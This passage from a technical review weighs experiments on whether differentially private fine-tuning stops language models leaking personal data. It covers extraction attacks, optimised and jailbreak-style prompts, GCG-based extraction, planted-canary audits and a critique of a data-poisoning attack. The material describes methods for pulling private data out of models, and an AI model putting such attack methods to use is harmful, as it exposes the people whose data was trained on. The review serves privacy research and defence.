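The proofs limit what a prompt can recover when a secret is hard to guess and appears in a single record. Much personal data doesn't meet both conditions, since names are easy to guess and people copy phone numbers from one document to another. The guarantee is weak for such data, so only experiments can show how much of it a DP-trained model leaks. The main experiments all fine-tune a public model with DP on text containing personal data. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning text but nothing the model learned earlier, which complicates some of the results.

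### Names in court cases, emails and reviews

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three datasets: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They trained each model once without DP and once with DP at ε = 8, with one record as the unit of privacy. They set δ to 1 divided by the number of records, which is looser than usually advised.

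Their extraction attack used no prompt optimisation. The team let each model write freely from an empty prompt, collected about four million tokens, and used software to tag people's names in the text. They discarded any name that also appeared in a longer sample from the public GPT-2, because it might not have come from the fine-tuning data. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters).

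| Dataset | Names recovered, no DP | Names recovered, ε = 8 | Generated names that were in the data, no DP | Generated names that were in the data, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Health reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The paper's main figure of about 3% of personal data still leaking from DP models comes from the court cases. The rate for the health reviews was twice as high. The share of court names recovered without DP rose with model size, from 9% for the smallest to 23% for GPT-2 Large, but with DP it stayed at about 3% for every size tested.

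These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies to each record, because many names appeared in more than one record. The team split each court case into separate facts and made each fact a record, so an applicant named in ten facts had ten records. At ε = 8 per record, the combined ε for that name is 80. The average name appeared in 4.7 records of the court data and 11.7 of the Enron data. Names that appeared only once sometimes leaked from the ordinary models, but never from the DP models.

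Lukas and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the person who contributes a record from the person it describes. If six members of the rowing club each write an email about Ilse Varga's illness, DP hides whether any one of them wrote an email, but it doesn't hide the illness.

Repetition may not account for all of the 3%, though. Discarding the names that public GPT-2 produces removes those that any English text generator might write. But a model fine-tuned on court cases also learns what sort of names appear in them, so it would sometimes generate a real applicant's name even if that applicant's records were missing from its training data. The reviews mostly contain first names, which are even easier to match by chance. The published extraction rates don't subtract the rate for a model fine-tuned on different court cases, which would be a fairer baseline.

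The team also tested attackers who knew more. Given the text around a missing name in a court case, their attack on GPT-2 Large found the name 18.3% of the time without DP and 0.6% with it. When also given a list of 100 candidates, it picked the right name 70% of the time without DP and 8.3% with it. Random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. For a name in one record, the formula for easy secrets allows a success rate of up to 99.97% at ε = 8, far above the 8.3% this attack reached.

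The team never recovered a real phone number from the DP model trained on Enron, but they did recover email addresses. The addresses were about as long in tokens as the phone numbers, but they usually resembled the owner's name. Min-entropy theory predicts this difference. Removing names from the text with tagging software before DP training reduced extraction from the court data to 0%, and the success rate with 100 candidates to 1%.

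### Optimised prompts against a DP model

Lukas and colleagues left open whether better prompts would recover more personal data. In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) built an attack that searches for good prompts and ran it against a model trained with DP. Their attacker can query the fine-tuned model and see its token probabilities, but has no access to its weights or fine-tuning data.

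The attacker therefore runs the search on a surrogate, a different model whose training data they have. A program has the surrogate generate many texts from each of a set of very short prompts and counts the real email addresses, phone numbers or names that appear. From the prompts with the highest counts, it chooses ones that lead the model to write different kinds of text. The search scores outputs and uses no gradients.

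The attacker then tries the 20 chosen prompts on the target model. A second program sets how often to use each one, favouring prompts that have been used less and those whose results have a high probability under the target model. Each attack generated 200,000 texts, or about 51 million tokens, more than ten times as many as Lukas and colleagues collected from each model.

The team fine-tuned four models: GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (about 120 million parameters each), Apple's OpenELM (270 million) and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion). They fine-tuned each model once on Enron emails and once on TREC, a collection of emails from World Wide Web Consortium mailing lists. Without DP, the attack recovered the most email addresses (6,079) and phone numbers (2,954) from Phi-2 fine-tuned on Enron.

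They tested DP only on GPT-Neo, again with ε = 8 and δ equal to 1 divided by the number of records. The table gives the number of distinct items recovered with prompts found on a pretrained surrogate.

| Data | Distinct items in the fine-tuning data | Recovered, no DP | Recovered, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email addresses | 75,307 | 2,513 | 111 |
| Enron phone numbers | 19,228 | 2,008 | 633 |
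| Enron names | 163,420 | 24,590 | 7,943 |
| TREC email addresses | 21,093 | 740 | 28 |
| TREC phone numbers | 2,521 | 146 | 0 |
| TREC names | 28,441 | 5,009 | 1,558 |

DP reduced the number of recovered email addresses by about 96% on both datasets, but the number of recovered names by only about two-thirds. On TREC, the attack recovered hundreds of email addresses longer than ten tokens without DP and none with it. Long addresses usually have more parts that a model can't predict, so the model has to store more to reproduce them.

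Optimising the prompts achieved surprisingly little. The team compared it with a standard method that samples text from the model without a chosen prompt. Under DP, the optimised prompts recovered 111 email addresses and 633 phone numbers from the Enron model, against 101 and 541 with the standard method. For names in TREC, one version of unprompted sampling recovered 2,236, more than the optimised prompts did. The gains were also small without DP, where optimisation raised the number of Enron email addresses from 2,477 to 2,513. Because optimisation hardly helped against the unprotected model, this attack is a weak test of whether DP withstands optimisation.

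The 633 phone numbers need an explanation, since Lukas and colleagues found none in their DP model trained on the Enron emails, and Keum and colleagues found none in theirs trained on TREC. One likely reason is that GPT-Neo had already been pretrained on the Enron emails without DP. Keum and colleagues don't report how many of the numbers GPT-Neo could produce before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the 633 the guarantee covered. The Enron emails' presence in the pretraining data may also have helped the search, which scored prompts by the personal data they extracted from GPT-Neo's pretraining set. It can't have helped much, though, because prompts found on a surrogate fine-tuned on TREC, and scored against TREC, recovered almost as many Enron phone numbers under DP (627).

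Some of the numbers may also be lucky guesses, because a DP model could learn the first six digits if many Enron staff shared them. The published counts include only correct items, so they don't show how many wrong ones an attacker would have to sort through.

The bound also depends on the number of guesses. If each of the 200,000 texts contained a new candidate, the attacker would have 200,000 guesses at any particular secret. For a random ten-digit number in a single email, the upper limit on the chance of a correct guess at ε = 8 would then be about 6%, compared with 3 in 10 million for a single guess (ignoring δ in both cases).

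One of the team's results complicates the pretraining explanation. As an alternative to DP, they removed repeated passages from the fine-tuning emails and trained normally. The attack recovered only 50 email addresses and 94 phone numbers from this version of the Enron model, fewer than under DP, even though this GPT-Neo had also seen the Enron emails in pretraining. Normal fine-tuning may overwrite more of a model's earlier learning than DP fine-tuning does, but the paper doesn't test this. Removing repeated passages worked much less well on TREC, where the attack still recovered 609 email addresses.

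DP also made the model considerably worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, rose from 5.4 to 28.6 on Enron and from 6.9 to 21.5 on TREC. Removing repeated passages raised perplexity less, to 18.4 and 12.2. Some of DP's privacy gain may therefore come from the model learning less about everything, including how to write a realistic email.

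### Preference training and DP together

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues tested DP alongside a method much closer to refusal training. They trained models on synthetic financial documents and two sets of German hospital records, using tasks such as writing a follow-up plan from a discharge summary. Personal data appeared only in the input documents, not in the answers the models were trained to produce.

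The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. In each pair, the preferred text had its personal data masked and the rejected text had it in full. The team also used a system prompt to tell the model to withhold all personal data. They tried DP alone, DPO alone, and DP followed by DPO on the discharge summaries.

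The attacker has the 50 tokens that preceded a name in the original document and asks the model to continue the text. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also has the name's first letter. The table counts the distinct names that Llama 3.2 1B got right. The attacker could draw 32 random continuations per name for the discharge summaries, but got only the most likely continuation for the financial documents.

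| Training | Financial documents | Discharge summaries | Discharge summaries, with first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public model) | 1,758 | 37 | 205 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,720 | 46 | 165 |
| DP, ε = 6 | 1,767 | 44 | 201 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO | 1,167 | 33 | 115 |
| DP, then DPO | not tested | 53 | 191 |

The public model, in the table's first row, had never seen the hospital's private records, so the names it got right must have been guesses or must have followed from the prompt. It got about as many right as the DP model did. Ordinary fine-tuning added little or nothing to these counts, so DP had almost no leakage to prevent. Without the first row, the table would seem to show that DP barely helps and that DPO works better.

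DPO can push the count below that of the public model because it makes the model less likely to write any name, including one it has only guessed. DP isn't designed to suppress such guesses. DPO's effect was much stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 continuations per name and no first letter, that model produced 7 distinct correct names after DPO, compared with 79 after DP training and 101 before any fine-tuning.

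A broader count compared each output with every name in the discharge summaries, not just the name that belonged in that place. The DP model averaged 327 matches over three training runs, well below both ordinary fine-tuning (1,562) and the public model (1,940), whose matches were pure guesses. Repetition may explain some of DP's apparent advantage, because the team saw DP models sometimes repeat themselves under this attack, and repetitive output matches fewer names. A single run at ε = 2 had 1,143 matches, about seven times as many as the corresponding run at ε = 6, although its privacy guarantee was stronger. Differences of this size probably reflect unstable training more than privacy.

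Szep and colleagues give the same reason as Lukas and colleagues for why DP may not stop leaks, and their hospital letters illustrate it. The sample letter names the clinic's director and several doctors as well as the patient. The director's name appears in many letters, so DP isn't meant to stop a model from learning it. If doctors and patients are counted together, the total doesn't separate leaks of such names from the leak that would matter most, that of a patient's name from a single letter.

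The team also tried three hand-written prompts, some in the style of jailbreaks, on the models without DP. By the broad count, one prompt raised the number of distinct names from the DPO model from 1,009 to 17,132, close to the 17,282 from the public model with the same prompt. Most of these matches may be guesses, but DPO clearly stopped suppressing names when the wording of the request changed. The team didn't run these prompts on the DP model or on the one with both kinds of training. Doing so would have been a small version of the experiment this field lacks.

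### Planted secrets, clipping and noise

Noor and colleagues avoided much of the uncertainty about guessing by planting their 800 secrets in a fine-tuning set of about 83,000 examples. Without DP, the models reproduced only a few of the secrets with one copy, but two of the four models reproduced every secret with 50 copies. To confirm that the extra copies caused the difference, the team varied the number of copies of each of 50 secrets. Extraction from Gemma-2-2B rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 98% with fifty.

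Their study also separates the two parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise. The team trained each model normally, with clipping alone, and with both at ε = 5. The table gives the percentage of secrets the model produced when given the text that preceded them. It omits training with both clipping and noise, for which every entry would be zero.

| Model | 10 copies, ordinary | 10 copies, clipping | 20 copies, ordinary | 20 copies, clipping | 50 copies, ordinary | 50 copies, clipping |
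|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.4 | 2.2 | 94.7 | 38.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88.1 | 40.8 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 61.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 45.0 |

Clipping alone helped most when there were few copies of a secret. With fifty copies, it made no difference to three of the models, and Gemma-3-1B leaked more with it than without. This makes sense because fifty copies can each push the weights a small distance in the same direction, and there is no noise to hide the total. Clipping also did little harm to accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 79% after ordinary training, 81% with clipping, and 47% with clipping and noise. The noise therefore accounts for the extra protection and nearly all of the lost accuracy.

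VaultGemma is in the table because Google pretrained it with DP. The privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data, and the model leaked nearly half of the secrets added in fine-tuning when there were fifty copies of each. Its apparent resistance at ten copies depended on the training settings. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen for each model, VaultGemma leaked 95.8% of the secrets with ten copies and Gemma-3-1B leaked 93.6%.

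The second set of runs makes the result for DP more convincing. At ε = 3, 5 and 8, the attacks extracted no secret with 1, 10 or 50 copies from any model. Some of these models had learned their tasks well. At ε = 5, Gemma-2-2B scored 79% on the sentence test, and when asked to list the personal data in a passage, it gave exactly the right answer 86% of the time. Poor learning is therefore unlikely to explain why the attacks extracted none of these secrets from it. The model had learned to copy personal data from a passage in its prompt without memorising the planted data.

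### More protection than the proof promises

For most of the 800 secrets, the DP guarantee couldn't have predicted this outcome. Take a secret so random that nobody could guess it, and set κ to zero. With δ = 10⁻⁵, as in the experiment, one copy gives an extraction cap of 0.001%. Each further copy multiplies the cap by e⁵, or about 148, until the second limit takes over:

| Copies of the secret | Combined ε | Cap on extraction |
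|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 15 | 22% |
| 4 | 20 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 250 | 100%, to a hundred decimal places |

Once secrets have four or more copies in the training data, the proof doesn't rule out a model that reproduces almost all of them. Of the 800 secrets, 450 had five or more copies, and the attack extracted none of these. DP-SGD therefore protected them in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why, and a different attack, model or dataset could give another result without contradicting the theorem.

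The result of zero extractions is also uncertain. Eighty of the secrets had fifty copies each. If the true extraction rate for such secrets were 3.7%, an attack on 80 of them would still extract none about one time in twenty. The team repeated the test with four models and three random seeds, for a total of 960 attempts on these secrets. Those attempts aren't independent, because they all targeted the same 80 secrets. Any one model could still have an extraction rate of a few per cent.

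This margin applies only to the simple prompts that Noor and colleagues tested, and Nakka and colleagues extracted much more data from models without DP by varying their queries. Simple prompts are common in this research. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) also used a basic prompt attack, and a score for how likely a model is to produce a planted secret rather than alternatives.

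There is some evidence that the prompts failed because the models trained with DP had not memorised the secrets. Noor and colleagues ran a membership inference test on the secrets, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the second set of runs, the test scored above 0.96 on three of the four models without DP, and between 0.49 and 0.50 on all four with DP. Such a test can detect memorisation too weak for a model to reproduce the secret. However, its score averages over all the secrets, and only a tenth of them had fifty copies, so it could miss weak memorisation of those.

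### The missing experiment

These studies don't test the two safeguards together against jailbreaks. Keum and colleagues optimised prompts against a DP model, but the model, GPT-Neo, had no refusal training, and their search didn't use gradients. Szep and colleagues combined DP with training to withhold personal data, but didn't attack the combination with jailbreaks. Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no experiment that ran a gradient-guided jailbreak against a refusal-trained model with a finite ε for the personal data under attack.

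The components for a controlled attack exist. *GEP* (2025) adapts the GCG search to extract personal data from small chatbots. To find a patient's illness, GEP searches for a prompt that makes the model write the standard phrase that came just before the illness in the training text. The model may then write the illness next.

*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) provides a differentially private optimiser for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary DPO while keeping people's preferences between answers private. Both protect the data used to shape a model's answers. An experiment on memorised personal data wouldn't need that protection if the refusal examples contained nothing private, because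 ordinary refusal training would then be post-processing, which preserves the model's existing privacy guarantee.

A good design would compare four versions of one model: ordinary fine-tuning and DP fine-tuning, each with and without refusal training. The researchers would assign random nine-digit numbers to invented people and plant them in the fine-tuning data, some in one record and others in five or fifty. They would keep a matching set of numbers out of training to measure how often guessing succeeds. The refusal examples would concern other invented people. The researchers would optimise prompts from scratch for each refusal-trained version, targeting only a compliant opening and never the number itself.

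The researchers need the versions without DP to show that the attack works. The ordinary model should output many of the numbers when asked, refusal training should prevent this, and the optimised prompts should make the model output them again. If this doesn't happen, finding no numbers in the DP versions would reveal very little. The researchers should also report every candidate number the attack produces, since a jailbroken model may well output an invented one.

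For numbers that appear in a single record, theory already predicts the result. At ε = 2 with a tiny δ, the guarantee caps the chance of success at a few in a billion per guess, so extracting even one of a thousand secrets would point to a faulty implementation, an uncounted copy or an attack that had access to the answer. The guarantee offers no meaningful protection for numbers that appear in fifty records, but the experiment could show whether the protection that Noor and colleagues observed holds against a thorough search. If the search extracted none of a thousand such numbers, its extraction rate would probably be below 0.3%.

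## Audits with planted secrets, and a reported break of differential privacy

A DP guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm, and a developer's code may not implement that algorithm correctly. Suppose the developer clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient. One unusual example can then change an update by far more than the noise can hide. The privacy accountant would still output the same ε, because it calculates ε from the sampling rate, the noise level and the number of steps, not from the gradients.

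A privacy audit can catch such a mistake by attacking the finished model. The auditor plants made-up secrets, often called canaries, in the training data, measures how well an attack detects or recovers them, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that result.

### From correct guesses to a lower bound

In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor trains many models, half of them with a planted secret. An attack then judges from each model whether the secret was in its training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack answers "yes" for models trained with the secret, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it does so for the others. DP requires the first rate to be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. Solving for ε gives

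ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1%, ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7, so a developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake. A claim of ε = 4 is consistent with this result, but a better attack with a TPR of 80% at the same FPR would refute it, because ε would have to be at least ln 80, or about 4.4. An audit therefore gives only a lower limit on ε and can't prove a claim true, because nobody can try every attack.

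Training hundreds of language models for an audit is too expensive. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, used a method that needs only one training run. They generated 1,000 secrets, planted a random half of them in the training data, and guessed which ones the model had seen. Before the auditor looks at the model, the odds that any given secret was planted are even. Under ε-DP, the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. The auditor can skip doubtful cases, and Panda and colleagues made 100 guesses. About 84 correct guesses would show with 99% confidence that ε is at least 1.

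The number of guesses also limits what an audit can detect. Even if all 100 of 100 guesses are correct, the method gives a lower bound on ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so an audit of this size cannot contradict a claim of ε = 4, however badly the code leaks. Contradicting that claim would take about 250 guesses, all correct.

### Secrets that are easier to detect

Earlier audits of language models mostly planted strings of random tokens, and the attacks detected few of them. Panda and colleagues planted different secrets and used a simple attack, which only checks whether the model's loss on a secret is unusually low. It therefore needs the final model's token probabilities but not its weights. Most of their secrets were a single token placed after some other text. The most effective secrets used a token that they had added to the model's vocabulary and that occurred nowhere else in the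 training data. A model that has never trained on such a token treats it very differently from one that has.

Without DP, the attack on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters detected 49.6% of the new-token secrets at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of the random secrets. The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 4 on two datasets, adjusting either all the weights or only a small set of added ones. The table gives the average lower bound on ε over these four settings.

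| Planted secret | Lower bound, 95% confidence | Lower bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Unlikely pair of tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Token the model itself finds unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |

An auditor who used only random tokens would have found almost no leakage from the same training procedure. The lower bound fell to zero when the attack scored the text before the secret as well as the secret itself. It was also zero when training lasted 10 steps instead of 1,000, even though the team adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the same audit detects leakage from a model trained without DP.

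The best results were around 1.3, well below 4. The guarantee allows a record to make an outcome up to 55 times as likely (e⁴), while a lower bound of 1.3 shows only that some outcome became about 3.7 times as likely. The rest of the gap could exist because the proof overstates the possible leakage, or because this attack missed some of it. New tokens are also a deliberately extreme case. Real phone numbers use digits that occur throughout the training data, so they would probably be harder to detect with the same attack.

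Planting several copies of a secret also makes it easier to detect. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) does this in a test on fine-tuning, using secrets that include model-written text of medium predictability. However, repetition weakens the claim under test. With ten copies, a claim of ε = 4 per record becomes a claim of only ε = 40 for the ten together, and no practical audit could show a violation of that.

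### Scores that a correct guarantee rules out

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how much models adapted with DP leak in practice. They adapted public models, mainly Pythia 1B, to six datasets using four methods, which ranged from retraining all the weights to training a short prefix. The unit of privacy was a block of 256 tokens. Some datasets came from the models' pretraining data or resembled it, while others, such as German Wikipedia, were quite different.

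They measured membership inference by its AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training set than to a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The attack compares the adapted model with a reference model. In the stronger version, this is a "shadow" model that the attacker has adapted in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. In the weaker version, it is the public Pythia 1B. The table gives averages over the four adaptation methods.

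| Adaptation data | Reference model | AUC, no DP | AUC, ε = 8 | AUC, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining data | Shadow model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unlike the pretraining data | Public model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Like the pretraining data, or part of it | Shadow model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Like the pretraining data, or part of it | Public model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

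DP reduced the weaker attack almost to chance, even at ε = 8. The stronger attack still worked at ε = 8, and it worked somewhat better on data similar to the pretraining text. Exact overlap with the pretraining text made no difference. For a collection of books, the average AUC at ε = 8 was 0.76 for texts included in pretraining and 0.77 for the others. Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection requires an ε below about 0.1.

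The figures for ε = 8 are compatible with the guarantee, which at that level rules out almost nothing in a test with two possible answers, but the figures for ε = 0.1 are too high. Let p be the average probability that the attack scores a text from the training set higher than one from outside it. If the two texts swap places, the same ranking is wrong, and the attack produces it with probability 1 − p. A swap removes one unit and adds another, so it can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.2. Hence p ≤ e^0.2 (1 − p), so the AUC can be at most about 0.55, ignoring δ. The averages of 0.61 and 0.64 are above that limit, and one combination of dataset and method reached 0.80.

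The leakage that ε = 0.1 allows cannot explain these scores. The DP training may have had a fault, the tested texts may have spanned several units of privacy, or the attack may have had information about which texts were members. For example, if the shadow model trained on the texts that counted as non-members, comparing the two models would separate the groups even if the adapted model had leaked nothing. An explanation of this kind is plausible because, when Marek and colleagues retrained all the weights on the book collection, the AUC was 0.75 at ε = 8 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1, although real leakage should have fallen sharply. Running the same attack on a model that had trained on neither group of texts would help to settle the question, since the AUC should then be 0.5.

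Until then, the high scores at ε = 0.1 don't support the advice to make ε smaller. If the training code is faulty, a smaller nominal ε may not help, and if the attack is measuring something else, no ε will bring its score down to chance.

The benchmark also measured the exposure of planted strings, a score in bits for how highly the model ranks the real string among alternatives. With 256 alternatives, the maximum is about 8 bits, and a string that the model has not memorised averages 1.44. This test, which used no shadow model, measured an exposure of about 1.44 at ε = 0.1, as expected under the guarantee.

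### When guessing looks like leakage

An auditor can also try to extract planted secrets instead of detecting them. Extraction is closer to the harm that people worry about, but the auditor must estimate how often guessing would succeed. Che and colleagues proved a bound under which extracting 32% of the secrets would refute a claim of ε = 4 only if guessing succeeded less than about 0.6% of the time.

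They tested how much this matters by fine-tuning Pythia-410m with DP at ε = 4. They sampled the secrets from the public model, so that each was plausible text, and used a search to calculate the probability of the most likely continuation in each context. For one guess and a tolerated risk of 10%, their min-entropy formula gives a threshold of 9.09 bits. Guesses from the original model, which had not been trained on the secrets, matched 32.1% of the secrets below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. With only 39 secrets above the threshold, the true rate there could still be as high as 7.4%.

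The DP model reproduced no secrets on either side of the threshold. It did worse than guessing on the easy secrets, perhaps because the noise had disrupted what the model had learned before fine-tuning. If it had reproduced a third of the easy secrets, an auditor without a baseline might have reported a serious leak, even though the original model could have done as well.

Auditors can easily misjudge which secrets are safe to use if they check how improbable the chosen secret is under the original model. In one set of 240 secrets, this check wrongly placed 140 above the threshold. The error arises because min-entropy depends on the most likely value, not the one the auditor drew. If half the members of a club use the same password, drawing an unusual one for the test doesn't make the club's passwords hard to guess. Random digits avoid the problem because every value is equally likely.

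Pretraining text can distort an audit in a similar way. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits systems that put private examples in the prompt, notes that a model may recognise a planted secret it saw in pretraining. The attack then produces more false positives as well as more true positives, so a high detection rate alone no longer indicates a leak.

Che and colleagues also looked for direct violations of the DP bound. They trained Pythia-410m at seven values of ε between 0.05 and 16, with one, two, four or eight copies of each secret. For each of the 28 combinations, they measured how much training on a secret improved a prediction score that runs from 0 to 1. The improvement never exceeded 0.006, and the models reproduced none of the secrets. Without DP, the improvement grew from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight.

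Most of these combinations could not have revealed a violation. For one copy at ε = 1, the guarantee allows an improvement of up to 0.46, so a measurement near zero is only weak evidence that the guarantee holds. Only eight of the 28 combinations had a limit low enough for a violation to show up clearly, and none of the eight showed one. The strictest limit was 0.025, for one copy at ε = 0.05, and the measured change there was slightly negative. These eight results are good evidence that the training code worked as intended, at least for secrets of this kind.

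Che and colleagues show that audits based on a model's loss can miss text that a suitable prompt recovers word for word.

### A reported way around differential privacy

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) report an attack that they say bypasses DP. The attacker tampers with training so that the model memorises someone else's secret unusually sharply, then compares the model's loss on candidate values to find the real one. When ordinary models were poisoned this way, they gave the right value a probability above one half for nearly all of 100 planted secrets, such as made-up social security numbers.

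The test against DP is much smaller, with a single nine-digit secret and one model, GPT-2 Small. The team trained the model with DP-SGD at six noise levels, with and without poisoning, and ranked the candidates by how sharply the loss rose around each. The table shows the results with poisoning.

| Noise multiplier σ | Reported ε | Validation loss | Position of the real secret |
|---|---|---|---|
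| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | 51 to 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | 51 to 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 6 to 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |

The secret ranked first only in runs for which the paper lists ε as infinite. The results for ε = 10, 100 and 500 are hard to interpret because Al Mamun and colleagues don't state how many candidates they ranked. A secret would reach the top 100 by chance once in ten million attempts if they ranked all billion nine-digit numbers, but every time if they ranked only 100.

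Other figures in the paper suggest that the list was short. At ε = 10, the secret's score was 0.67 standard deviations below the average of the false candidates. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores, implies that at least 31% of the false candidates scored higher. If the secret was still in the top 100, the list had at most about 320 candidates, assuming that the average and the ranking used the same list. A candidate picked at random from 320 would be in the top 100 about 31% of the time and in the top 50 about 16%. If the scores followed a bell curve, the list had only about 130 candidates, and chance alone would put the secret in the top 100 about three-quarters of the time.

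At both ε = 10 and ε = 100, the real secret looked less like a memorised value than the average false one did. The team reports that the secret never reached the top 100 without poisoning, which could mean that poisoning had some effect even at these values of ε. But the paper gives no scores for the runs without poisoning, and one secret is not enough to tell an effect from luck.

### Why poisoning and loss queries stay within the guarantee

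The definition of DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which an attacker wrote every record except one. The poisoned records are in both datasets, and only the secret's record differs. Those records may make the model much more sensitive to the secret's record, but DP-SGD still clips that record's gradient and adds noise, and the proof already allows for the worst possible set of other records. The guarantee would weaken only if the poisoned records were derived from the secret, because they would then count as further records about it. That is not the case in this attack, since the attacker knows the secret's format but not its value.

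In the DP test, the attacker could also change the training objective. This doesn't void the guarantee either, as long as the program still clips each example's gradient separately and adds the stated noise. If the attacker could switch off the clipping or the noise, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the model would not have been trained with DP.

The guarantee also covers attacks that compare losses. The loss on any candidate is a function of the weights, so ranking the candidates is post-processing. The weights determine the whole loss surface, so the guarantee covers the dip around the secret as well. This contradicts Al Mamun and colleagues, who argue that DP limits a record's influence on the weights but not the shape of the loss surface, and that the dip survives because clipping and noise affect the secret and its neighbours together.

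For a random nine-digit number at ε = 10, the guarantee limits the chance that the right number ranks first out of a billion to 22 in a million, ignoring δ. A method that regularly did better would show that the training code or the claimed ε was wrong. With only 320 candidates, the secret has a one in 320 chance of ranking first even if its record is left out of training. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the guarantee then allows the secret to rank first more than 99.99% of the time, so even a perfect result at ε = 10 would not have shown a violation. A proper test would need far more than 22,000 equally likely candidates, and many secrets instead of one. With a million candidates, for example, the limit is 2.2%, so a success rate of 10% over enough secrets would show a violation.

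At ε = 100 and above, the guarantee has no practical content for a nine-digit number, since e¹⁰⁰ is a number with 44 digits.

### What the low-noise runs show

With σ = 0.0001, one example's clipped gradient can be 10,000 times as large as the standard deviation of the noise in the same direction. The privacy loss for a record used in a single step can then be around 50 million, when even a loss of 10 means weak protection. Any Gaussian noise gives a finite ε when δ is above zero, but an ε this large provides no meaningful limit on leakage. Such a run is in effect training with clipping alone, and Noor and colleagues had already found that some models trained that way leaked every planted secret that had fifty copies.

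The experiment is still informative about training of this kind. Using DP-SGD gives no assurance of privacy if the developer has reduced the noise to almost nothing to preserve accuracy. Al Mamun and colleagues are right that this is tempting, because in their setting the validation loss rose from 0.71 with almost no noise to 4.81 at ε = 10. But Noor and colleagues trained a larger model that remained fairly accurate at ε = 5, so Al Mamun and colleagues go too far in concluding from one small model that noise strong enough to stop the attack makes a model useless.

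The low-noise runs also show that tests of generated text can miss memorisation. The model's most likely continuation never contained the secret at any noise level, yet with the least noise the loss ranking put the secret first by a wide margin. An attacker who can read token probabilities may therefore recover a number that the model would not write out. The extraction tests at ε = 5 that found no planted secrets used only generated text, so they could have missed such memorisation. Membership tests in the same study also did no better than chance, which makes this less likely.

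Poisoning appears to have been essential to this result, since without it the secret was not among the top 100 even at the lowest noise level. This matters most for secrets with several copies in the training data, which DP-SGD has so far protected better than the theorem requires. An attacker who can add training data might remove that extra protection without violating the guarantee. The tests with repeated secrets at ε = 5 did not include such an attacker.

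## Released and deployed systems: what they leak and what privacy costs

An auditor who plants secrets controls the training data, but someone studying a commercial chatbot from outside usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, which filters sit between the model and the user, or whether the system looked something up before replying. Outsiders can still show that a chatbot gives out training text, as researchers did with ChatGPT in 2023.

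### Training text from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first needed a way to recognise OpenAI's training data, which is secret. They merged four public training corpora into nine terabytes of web text and counted an output as memorised if it shared a verbatim passage of at least 50 tokens with that text. Apart from quotations, news articles that postdated the training data shared no passage longer than 25 tokens with it, so a 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method does miss a lot. Of 494 outputs, the team found 150 by searching the web by hand, but only 70 were in the corpora.

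With ordinary prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, seemed to leak almost nothing. Copied passages made up 0.02% of the tokens it wrote, a lower rate than for any open model in the study. The rate for a related model without chat training was about 0.85%.

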